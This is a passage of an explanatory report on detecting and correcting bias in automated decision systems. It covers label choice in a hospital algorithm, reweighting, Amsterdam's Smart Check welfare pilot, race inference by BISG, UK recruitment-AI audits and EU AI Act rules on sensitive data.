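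A company could also try to delete the proxies, but many useful features correlate slightly with a protected characteristic, and a model can combine several weak proxies into a strong one. *Manage AI Bias Instead of Trying to Eliminate It*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article by consultants at Oliver Wyman, mentions algorithms that identified the race of 93% of patients from anonymised medical images. A deployer cannot change a language model's training data, and removing information from the model itself can also fail to reduce bias. In *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), suppressing the gender signal inside two language models made their recommendations more biased.

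Deleting group labels from the data also hinders other ways of reducing bias. Reweighting the data and constraining training both require knowing which group each past case belongs to, and adjusting scores by group requires knowing each new applicant's group.

### Collecting more balanced data

Adding training examples from an underrepresented group often makes a model's predictions about that group more accurate, but it can't correct features that measure one group less well than another.

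*Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity* (Li, Bzdok and colleagues, 2022) tested how much balancing the training data by race would reduce bias on its own. The researchers first trained models to predict 36 measures of behaviour and ability, such as vocabulary and working memory, from brain scans of American children aged nine to eleven, 56% of whom were white. They then trained new models on equally large sets of white children only, Black children only, or half of each. They tested these models on white and Black children matched for traits such as age and for their actual scores on the measures.

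| Children in the training data | Measures predicted better for white children | Better for Black children | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White only | 25 | 1 | 10 |
| Half and half | 22 | 5 | 9 |
| Black only | 18 | 8 | 10 |

Predictions for Black children improved as their share of the training data rose. But even when the models were trained only on data from Black children, the measures they predicted better for white children outnumbered those they predicted better for Black children.

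Li and colleagues could not say why, but they suspected the preparation of the scans, which used a standard brain template and a map of brain regions derived mostly from white people. They also doubted that all the psychological tests measured the same thing in both groups. A later study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, found that education and substance use statistically accounted for a substantial part of the link between race and brain connectivity, so differences in how people live may matter too.

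The result was more limited than the business press suggested. In the Fortune article *Why eliminating A.I. bias is harder than it seems*, Kahn (2022) reported that the system trained only on Black Americans still performed worse on Black patients, but did not mention the eight measures on which it did better. Many of the 36 measures were also hard to predict from any patient's scan. Only ten passed the researchers' modest test of predictability when they used the full dataset.

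Kahn's broader point that bias can enter long before anyone assembles a training set also applies to businesses. If a hiring game measures reaction time badly for people with a tremor, collecting data from more of them will not fix the measurement. When a system fails simply because a group is rare in its training data, as when call-routing software misunderstands regional accents, adding more examples from that group is a good first step.

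### Changing the label

More data doesn't help if a model learns to predict the wrong thing. In the best-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

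The product was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Its developers left race out and chose each patient's total medical costs in the following year as the label. Costs were easy to obtain from insurance claims, and sicker patients generally had higher costs. But Black patients' costs averaged $1,801 a year less than those of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that come with poverty, such as difficulty getting transport and time off work, and to Black patients' relations with doctors, including mistrust and discrimination.

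The model reproduced this difference. The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. Black patients at that threshold had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. To estimate the effect, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

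Checking the scores against their label, cost, would have missed this. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, so the score was fair to both groups as a prediction of costs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes the same point about conventional validation, under which cost would have passed as a reliable and well-measured label.

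Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients' records, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted total costs, and 26.7% in the model that predicted the number of chronic conditions needing care. However, the chronic-conditions model was worse at identifying high-cost patients. Those it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

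Doctors could override the product's advice for patients below the automatic threshold, but this corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with what would have been 18.3% if the programme had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer confirmed the finding on its own data from more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new label that combined costs with health. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the new label reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

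Few companies could repeat the exercise so easily. The hospital could compare its cost data with diagnoses and blood tests, whereas an employer may have only managers' ratings. A better label can still help, even if it covers only a small sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for choosing the least biased of several labels, and tests it on this same health-care problem with only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. An employer could ask trained assessors to score a few hundred samples of real work, then compare those scores with the managers' ratings for each group.

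A biased label also changes which features a model should use. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that adding a feature can make predictions worse when the label differs systematically from the outcome that matters, although developers usually assume that extra information can only help. For example, two people may have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offences. Yet a model that includes neighbourhood will correctly predict more future arrests for that person, and so overstate their risk of crime. Leaving neighbourhood out improves the model's predictions of crime, even though it makes its predictions of arrests less accurate.

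A company can have good reason to delete some columns from its training data, though not necessarily the sensitive ones. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues propose dropping a feature if, with the other features held fixed, higher values of it predict a higher label but a lower true outcome, or the reverse. A company seldom observes the true outcome, so to apply this rule it has to reason about how its records were produced.

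### Reweighting past cases

Sometimes a company has only one label and suspects that past decisions favoured one group. It can keep every case and make some count more than others during training. A common formula for the weights is:

w(group, label) = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

Each combination of group and label gets a weight equal to the share of cases that would fall into it if group and label were unrelated, divided by the share that actually does. Combinations that are rarer than expected get a weight above 1, and more common ones get a weight below 1.

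In a hypothetical set of 100 past applicants, 60 are from group A and 40 from group B. The company hired 36 from A and 12 from B, or 48 in all. Hired applicants from A make up 0.36 of the cases, but if hiring were unrelated to group they would make up 0.60 × 0.48 = 0.288, so each gets a weight of 0.288 / 0.36 = 0.8.

| | Past cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hired | 36 | 0.80 | 28.8 |
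| A, rejected | 24 | 1.30 | 31.2 |
| B, hired | 12 | 1.60 | 19.2 |
| B, rejected | 28 | 0.74 | 20.8 |

Before weighting, the hiring rate was 60% in group A and 30% in group B. After weighting, it is 48% in both (28.8 out of 60 in A and 19.2 out of 40 in B). A postcode that only revealed an applicant's group would no longer help a model predict the label.

Equal rates in the training data do not guarantee equal rates in the results, though. Suppose 40 applicants in A hold a certain certificate and the company hired 30 of them, while 16 applicants in B hold it and the company hired 10. In the original data, 71% of certificate holders were hired, compared with 18% of everyone else. In the weighted data the figures are about 70% and 19%, so the certificate predicts hiring almost as well as before. A model that selects the holders will choose 67% of A and 40% of B, an impact ratio of 0.6. Whether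 that is acceptable depends on whether the job requires the certificate.

Reweighting also leaves the labels unchanged. If the company unfairly rejected a good applicant from B, that applicant still counts as a rejection, only with a weight of 0.74. The weights balance only the groups someone chose to include. Balancing combinations of groups, such as older women from a minority, requires a separate weight for each combination, and when a combination has only two or three past cases, those few people may strongly influence the model.

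### Constraints and adjusted scores

Developers can also build a fairness requirement into training. Training normally searches for the model with the smallest error. Developers can restrict this search to models whose gap between groups stays below a set limit, or minimise a sum such as error + λ × gap, where a larger λ gives the gap more weight. Unlike reweighting, this works directly on the model's output, so it can limit the effect of a feature like the certificate.

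How many mistakes a constraint causes depends on the base rates. In the first hiring example, the model selected 500 people from A and 200 from B, matching the number of suitable applicants in each group. Equal selection rates would require selecting 350 from each. At least 150 suitable people in A would then be rejected, and at least 150 unsuitable people in B would be selected. If the company's records understate how many people in B are suitable, the constraint would cause fewer mistakes than this, and perhaps none.

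A model that meets a fairness constraint on its training data may not meet it when used on different people. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) tests how well several training methods handle this problem by changing the proportions of the groups in two standard datasets, on income and on reoffending, without retraining the models. One of the methods, Shifty, returns no model when it cannot find one that meets its fairness limit, which happened in up to five of ten runs at a given setting. This can delay a company's launch, but it is safer than deploying a model that stops being fair when the applicants change.

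A company can also intervene at the last stage, the output, by leaving the model as it is and using a different cut-off for each group, say 0.50 for A and 0.45 for B. This is quick and requires no access to the training data, so even a deployer that bought its system from a vendor could do it. It can't improve the ranking within a group, so if the model doesn't separate good applicants from bad ones in B, a lower cut-off lets in more of both. It may also be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

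Adjusted scores can also drift out of balance once the system is in use. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that true and false positive rates stay the same when base rates change, provided that suitable and unsuitable people in each group are otherwise unchanged, but some other measures can shift. For example, a model might have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. If 50% of group A and 20% of group B are suitable, it selects 45% of A and 24% of B, an impact ratio of 0.53. If B's base rate rises to 35%, the same model selects 34.5% of B and the ratio becomes 0.77. An employer that had set its cut-offs to equalise selection rates would find them unequal after such a change.

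### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Outsiders can rarely compare a system before debiasing, after debiasing and in use. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations of deployed systems exist, even in the public sector. Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, is the exception, and few companies have given outsiders as much access as the city did. Amsterdam released the code and several versions of the model to journalists. Privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city sent back totals for each group, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

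Caseworkers in Amsterdam decide which welfare applications to pass to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began work on a model that aimed to send fewer people to investigators and choose them more accurately.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint account by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the city designed its welfare model. The city chose a model whose reasoning people can inspect. Its 15 features included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and the designers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and set the cut-off score for a flag at 0.56.

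The city also consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council's members persuaded the designers to use fewer features, but in March 2022 the members called for the project to end, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

To test the first model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city chose to measure bias by the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city then measured its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do, and found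 the opposite bias: they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

In response, the team reweighted the training data by nationality. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whom past investigators had labelled "investigation-worthy" and more to those they had cleared, and did the reverse for Western applicants. Before reweighting, non-Western applicants, like group A in the worked example, had a larger share of the positive labels than of the cases.

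This worked on the test data, where Lighthouse Reports confirmed that the model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The bias against men, which the team had not tried to correct, remained. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could still hide unequal results for migrant women or migrants in particular postcodes.

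The city ran the reweighted model on real applications from June to August 2023 (April to July, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register), and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Over nearly 1,600 applications, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

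In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte. Decisions went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The register entry, last edited in September 2025, still describes the model as treating groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

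### Why the bias reversed

The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but something else must also have differed between the test and the pilot. The team reweighted by nationality only, yet the difference between men and women reversed too. On the earlier applications, the reweighted model had still disadvantaged men.

The cut-off was almost certainly too low. Cases labelled "investigation-worthy" were heavily overrepresented in the training data, so the model would predict far too many problems. Weights like those in the worked example cannot correct this, because they leave the overall share of positive labels unchanged at 48 in 100. Lighthouse Reports found many more false positives relative to false negatives in the pilot, which fits this explanation. A low cut-off accounts for the excess investigations but doesn't readily explain why the errors moved from one group to the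 other. Lighthouse Reports treats the two problems separately.

The applicants may also have changed, since the test data were more than a year older than the pilot. This would affect the city's chosen measure, the share of a group that the model wrongly flags, which equals the false positive rate × (1 − base rate). In the first test, the base rates were about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants, so equal shares of wrongly flagged people require a false positive rate about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. If both base rates then fell to the same low level, non-Dutch applicants would again be wrongly flagged more often, which is the opposite of what happened. For the reversal to occur, either the base rate of Dutch applicants fell much further than that of non-Dutch applicants or the false positive rates changed, and nobody has shown that either happened.

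The subjective labels affect the measurement as well as the training, because the reviewer's judgment determines whether a flag counts as wrong. The pilot's errors fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' errors, women and Dutch nationals. This may be because staff more readily concluded that these applicants had done nothing wrong, whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them. But staff also reviewed the first model's flags, where the pattern was reversed, so this explanation works only if the reviewers or their standards changed in between.

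The gap could also be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 women were wrongly flagged, compared with 80 men, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would occur by chance only about one time in thirty. The city reported results for eight groupings, including three by age and two by parenthood, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a large gap by chance.

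A large percentage from a small pilot is weak evidence on its own. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) simulated decisions about when to intervene in a system. In all five situations tested, reacting only to the size of a gap led to worse decisions than also weighing the statistical evidence. But when bias was very rare, the version of the evidence-weighing rule that its designers had tuned in advance led to intervention too late.

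The excess of flags, the unrepresentative training cases and the subjective labels are well established, but the cause of the reversal is not. The evidence is also limited because the city ran the journalists' tests itself and could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. That might have settled whether the reversal was real, but it would also have exposed more applicants to a model that the city could not show to be fair.

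### Does reducing one bias always increase another?

Generalizing from Smart Check, Lighthouse Reports argues that when base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". The Oliver Wyman consultants in MIT Sloan Management Review go further and call fairness "mathematically impossible".

The theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues rule out equality on every measure at once, but they do not show that moving towards equality on one measure always means moving away from it on another. The hiring example provides a counterexample. Suppose the employer started with a worse model, which selected 400 suitable and 200 unsuitable applicants from A, and 100 suitable and 80 unsuitable applicants from B. It then found a better work sample test and arrived at the model described earlier.

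| Measure | Worse model: A, B | Gap in points | Better model: A, B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80%, 50% | 30 | 80%, 80% | 0 |
| Precision | 67%, 56% | 11 | 80%, 80% | 0 |
| False positive rate | 40%, 10% | 30 | 20%, 5% | 15 |
| Selection rate | 60%, 18% | 42 | 50%, 20% | 30 |

The base rates are still 50% and 20%, but every gap is smaller. Better information about applicants, especially those in the group with the least accurate predictions, can reduce several biases at once.

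The claim is closer to the truth when a company has no new information and can only move errors from one group to another. Reweighting and adjusted cut-offs mostly do this, and the same happened with Smart Check. As the gap between groups in how often applicants were wrongly flagged closed, the gap in how often a flag was wrong grew substantially. Flags on Dutch applicants had been wrong more often from the start.

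When reducing bias by one measure increases it by another, the increase matters only if both measures reflect harms that someone should care about. A health-care model that ranked patients accurately by illness would look biased when checked against costs, because Black patients would go on to cost less than white patients with the same score. Hospitals looking for the sickest patients could accept that gap.

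Lighthouse Reports also found that full-time parents had been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged from the start, and that reweighting by nationality widened this gap. The city did not notice because its bias analysis had never included whether applicants had children. Reducing bias against one group can easily increase it against another when the groups overlap and share features, though this is not mathematically inevitable.

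## Finding out which groups people belong to

A company can't calculate selection rates by race or disability without knowing the race or disability of the people it judged. In the worked example, an employer with no group data would know only that its model selected 700 of 2,000 applicants, or 35%. That figure would be the same whether the model selected 35% of each group or 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

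Many companies hold no data on which groups people belong to, and in some cases the law forbids them to collect it. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans racial discrimination in lending, but the rules under it generally bar lenders from asking about race, except for mortgages, where another law requires them to ask. The reasoning behind this restriction is that a lender cannot directly discriminate by race if it doesn't know an applicant's race. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for organisations that want to check their own fairness. The Americans with Disabilities Act also generally bars employers from asking applicants about disabilities before making a job offer.

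In the EU and the UK, the data protection law GDPR counts ethnic origin and health, which covers disability, among its "special categories" of personal data. Companies may process these only under a limited set of exceptions. Sex and age are not special categories, so companies can measure bias by them more easily.

Other companies think they don't need the data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited vendors of recruitment AI and published its findings in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). It found that vendors that did not compare selection rates between groups usually relied on removing demographic details and proxies for them from the model's inputs.

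### Asking people, or finding someone who has

A company that wants to fill the gap has four main options.

| Source of group data | Accuracy | Legal position | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-report | High for those who answer | Possible with explicit consent in the EU and UK; mostly closed to US lenders outside mortgages | People who don't answer |
| Inference from name and address | Varies widely between groups; useless for disability | US regulators have used it; the ICO considers it inadequate | Many women who took a husband's name, minorities in affluent areas, small groups |
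| Linked outside data | High if the outside record is self-reported and the match is right | Depends on why the data were first collected | Anyone not in the outside record |
| Trusted third party | As good as the data it holds | EU rules restrict who may receive sensitive data | Anyone missing from its data |

Researchers judge the other methods by how well they match self-reports. The ICO recommends an optional survey. It praises a vendor of game-based assessments that sent candidates one after the games and used the answers to check whether its training and test data were representative. Not everyone answers such questions. For example, some of the pymetrics applicants did not report their race.

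Missing answers do little harm if the people who respond were selected about as often as those who don't, but they can badly distort the results if rejection makes people less willing to answer. In the worked example, suppose everyone in A is equally likely to respond, but in B 80% of the selected applicants respond and only 40% of the rejected ones do. The employer would count 160 selected applicants among 480 respondents from B, a selection rate of 33% instead of 20%. The impact ratio would appear to be 0.67 instead of 0.4. The employer can avoid this error by asking before applicants learn the result, though some may then worry that their answers will count against them.

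Sometimes an outside record already lists the group a person belongs to. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) used the voter files of six southern US states that record self-reported race, covering more than 38 million people. An insurer could match its customers to such a file by name and address. The match would miss everyone who isn't registered to vote, including all non-citizens, and could miss people who had moved or changed their name.

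Employers often have a smaller record, because they ask new staff about their ethnicity for equality monitoring. The ICO considers this data more accurate than inference, but warns that reusing it to test an AI tool is unlikely to comply with the UK rule that companies keep to the purpose for which they collected data. Employers also can't calculate a selection rate from this record alone, because it doesn't include rejected applicants.

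The last option is for the company to send its decisions to an organisation that already holds the group data, such as a national statistics office, and receive only totals for each group. Nobody at the company then learns any individual's ethnicity. The audit of the Dutch student grant rule came close to this by using national statistics. A total for a very small group, such as three people, can still reveal who they are, and few outside bodies hold usable records of disability.

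### Inferring race from a name and an address

When American companies and regulators have no self-reported data, they often turn to Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from two facts: how common each group is among people with that surname, and how likely members of each group are to live in that neighbourhood. Bayes' rule combines them:

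P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (the sum of the same product over all races)

Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two groups, and that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. Three in 10,000 Black people live in the applicant's neighbourhood, compared with one in 10,000 white people. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.40 × 0.0003 = 0.00012 for Black people and 0.60 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 for white people. Dividing the first result by the sum of the two, 0.00018, gives a 67% probability that the applicant is Black, compared with 40% from the surname alone.

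The calculation assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. This is often untrue, since relatives who share a surname may live near one another. The broad census categories also cause problems. McCartan and colleagues point out that Indian and Vietnamese Americans both count as "Asian", although they have different surnames and tend to live in different places.

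BISG also needs tables of surnames by race, which few countries publish. Even the US Census Bureau's tables cover only names that occur at least 100 times, and only a few racial categories (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026). Their paper, *ℓBISG*, replaces the tables with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. A list alone would mislead, because it includes "Lee" as an Asian surname when most Florida voters called Lee are white or Black. The method corrects for this by comparing where similar names are common with where each group lives. In tests on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, it was about as accurate as ordinary BISG, and it also worked for inferring religious sect in Lebanon. It would make inference technically possible in many more countries, whether or not their privacy laws allow it.

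In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used a version of BISG that includes first names to assign each of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters to the most likely group. Their counts give these rates of accuracy for individuals:

| Self-reported race | Voters | Labelled correctly | Labelled white |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 91% |
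| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 13% |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 32% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 21% |

The method correctly identified only 65% of Black voters and classified 140,072, nearly a third, as white. Xin and colleagues describe its accuracy for Black voters as relatively high, at 73.9%, but that figure is the precision, not the true positive rate.

Error rates also vary within a group. According to *STRATA* (2025), a paper on race inference in lending, BISG often misclassifies members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white. Dasanaike found that inference from names and addresses correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. Much of the difference arises because women who take the surname of a husband of another race appear to belong to his group.

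North Carolina's old voter files made it possible to test this explanation because they record women's names from before they changed them. Among Hispanic women who shared the surname of a partner of another race, the current name predicted race correctly for 10.9%, and the earlier name for 50.6%. For Asian women, the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%. An employer that used BISG to compare its treatment of Asian and white women would count many of the Asian women as white.

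### How wrong labels hide a gap

Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 applicants, and a model selects 60% of A and 40% of B. The impact ratio is 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The employer has no group data, so it infers each applicant's group from their name and address, and this method wrongly places a quarter of each group in the other.

| Inferred group | Really from A | Really from B | Selected in total | Measured selection rate |
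|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 750, of whom 450 selected | 250, of whom 100 selected | 550 of 1,000 | 55% |
| B | 250, of whom 150 selected | 750, of whom 300 selected | 450 of 1,000 | 45% |

The measured impact ratio is 45 / 55 = 0.82, so the model passes. The table records every selection correctly, and the employer's arithmetic is right. Mislabelling 23% of each group would have been enough for the model to pass.

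Chasalow and colleagues prove a general version of this for two groups in the same area, provided that selection does not depend on the name once race is known:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of "A" who are really B − share of "B" who are really A)

The measured gap here is 20 × (1 − 0.25 − 0.25) = 10 percentage points. An employer that knew both error shares could calculate the true gap from the measured one. It could estimate those shares by asking a sample of its own applicants to state their race, whereas error rates from North Carolina voters may not apply to people seeking jobs in Seattle.

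Analysts can count someone with a 67% probability of being Black as 0.67 of a Black applicant, rather than giving each person a single label. This keeps the uncertainty, but it treats people with the same surname and neighbourhood identically, so it misses any difference in how Black and white neighbours who share a surname fare. McCartan and colleagues tested several estimates on party registration in North Carolina, where they knew the true figures. The gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, but the most popular BISG estimate was 24.1.

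McCartan and colleagues' own method, BIRDiE, reached 48.5 points from the same probabilities. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, address and other recorded traits. That's plausible for many decisions but, as they acknowledge, not for a hiring tool that reacts to applicants' names. Married names can also violate the assumption. Dasanaike found that BIRDiE nearly doubled the apparent difference in party allegiance between Asian men and women, because the women it misclassified differed politically from other Asian women.

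Errors can also exaggerate a gap. Xin and colleagues matched the North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters when race was self-reported, and $3.42 higher when it was inferred. Mislabelling on its own would have shrunk the gap to $1.71, but the inference and the premiums both depended partly on postcode. The method was more likely to label people Black if they lived in areas with many Black residents, where insurance also tended to cost more. The overlap is unusually strong in these data because the premiums could vary only with postcode, age and sex. Still, a company that prices by area should expect some of the same effect.

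Despite these problems, American regulators used inference in a series of car loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, over objections that the method was too weak to support legal action. Colorado's more recent draft rules for testing insurers' models explicitly anticipate its use. Lenders who are not allowed to ask about race usually have no other way to measure bias. A large gap in inferred data is a good reason to investigate, but a result just above 0.8 does not reliably rule out bias.

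### What the UK audits found

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited vendors of AI recruitment tools, with the vendors' consent. The tools searched for candidates, scored CVs and interview answers, or assessed people through games. Many vendors monitored bias, often using the four-fifths rule as a minimum, and could show that they had changed a tool after finding a problem.

The data on candidates' groups was often the weak point. Several vendors inferred gender and ethnicity, frequently from a candidate's name alone, and generally could not show that the results were accurate enough to reveal bias. They could distinguish only broad ethnic categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian". Their monitoring covered gender, ethnicity and age at most, because a name or CV does not reliably indicate most other characteristics protected by British equality law. A vendor could therefore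 report finding no bias without having checked for bias against disabled people.

Candidates often didn't know that the vendor had inferred anything about them. The ICO treats inferred ethnicity as special category data, so vendors need the same legal grounds for holding it as if the candidate had stated it, but many had no such grounds. One vendor that searched large databases of potential candidates inferred their gender and ethnicity and let recruiters include or exclude people by group, but did not use the inferences to test for bias. An outside organisation ran the vendor's only bias test, using artificial data.

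Another vendor had not formally tested its tool's accuracy before launch and relied on it being "at least better than random". That is a very low standard even for an advisory tool, but the ICO was fairly lenient because the tool gave only indicative grades and recruiters could correct them. The ICO said the standard would usually fall short where a system makes decisions without human intervention.

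Some vendors also tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the recruiters who used their tools. Under data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor follows the controller's instructions. Several vendors called themselves processors even though they had used candidates' data to build a central model for all their clients. One vendor's privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiters' policies, which referred them back to the vendor's.

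The ICO made 296 recommendations, and the vendors accepted 97% in full and the rest in part. It told vendors that inferred characteristics to collect accurate information from candidates instead. When it published the results in November 2024, the ICO (2024) said it had confirmed that the vendors had carried out its recommendations, although the same announcement quotes one vendor as still "actively working" on its actions. The ICO published no new measurements of bias, so the effect on candidates is unknown.

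The ICO then examined employers' use of automated decisions in *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026), using information volunteered by more than 30 of them. The report found that many did not acknowledge making automated decisions and so lacked safeguards such as bias monitoring, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The firm reads the report as a sign that enforcement may follow.

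In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised how freely powerful technology companies can pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, and called on the government to act.

### Permission to use sensitive data

Equality law gives companies a reason to collect sensitive data, but privacy law discourages it. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) examines how the EU's AI Act tried to resolve this conflict. Article 10(5) of the Act originally let providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, process special categories of data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers are mainly the companies that develop a system, so an employer that bought a hiring tool could not rely on the provision to check its results.

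The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, according to the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The permission now extends to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The preamble states that bias can result from a deployer's actions as well as from development. These newly included organisations can use the permission only if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

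The wording changed during the negotiations. The European Commission had proposed to allow processing where "necessary", and the EU's data protection authorities advised keeping it strictly necessary. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains, the Council and the European Parliament restored the stricter test, and it is in the final text. Organisations also have to meet all of these conditions:

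- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and strong security measures include replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
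- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The ban on access by other parties makes it harder to involve a trusted third party. Read literally, it stops an employer that has collected applicants' ethnicity under Article 4a from giving the list to its vendor or an outside auditor. The vendor can still give its scores to the employer, which can then calculate totals by group. Amsterdam's staff did something similar with the journalists' tests. A statistics office that holds ethnicity data on other legal grounds could also return totals.

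Article 4a permits deployers to look for bias but expressly does not require them to. A company that does not want to know whether its system is biased can still decline to collect the data, unless another law requires it to check.

Critics object that the data are dangerous to hold, because a list of applicants' ethnicities or disabilities can leak, or a company can use it to discriminate. The British vendor that let recruiters filter candidates by inferred ethnicity shows that the second danger is real. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. The conditions come from the old Article 10(5), so the main change is that many more organisations may now use the exception, including some with little experience of protecting such records.

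The safeguards partly address this objection. Coded names, restricted access and prompt deletion of the data reduce the harm from a leak, and a ban on reuse makes it unlawful to use the data in hiring decisions. But the safeguards depend largely on the company policing itself, and applicants cannot see whether it does. Once the data is deleted, the company must also collect new data to find out whether a bias it thought it had corrected has returned.

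Refusing to collect the data also carries risks, especially for disabled people. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) warns that biased AI can harm them. An employer can't infer a tremor or dyslexia from a surname or postcode, so to learn whether its screening games disadvantage people with either condition, it has to ask applicants or find someone who has already asked.

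## Measuring the results of a system in use

Once a company knows which groups its applicants belong to, it can count how its system treats them. Tests before launch cannot replace this count, because the model has not yet met its real applicants, and because recruiters, cut-offs and job adverts later affect the results too. A company can monitor a system in eight steps:

1. Decide which decision to measure, such as the model's recommendation or the job offer.
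2. Choose the unit, which may be one job, one branch or one product.
3. Record each result with the person's group, the date, the model version and the cut-off.
4. Calculate each group's selection rate and impact ratio.
5. Test whether chance could explain the gap.
6. Correct for the number of tests.
7. Compare the results with those of the earlier or human process.
8. Repeat the exercise as applicants, jobs and models change.

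The arithmetic is simple, but the choices around it can reverse the verdict.

### Which decision, and for which job

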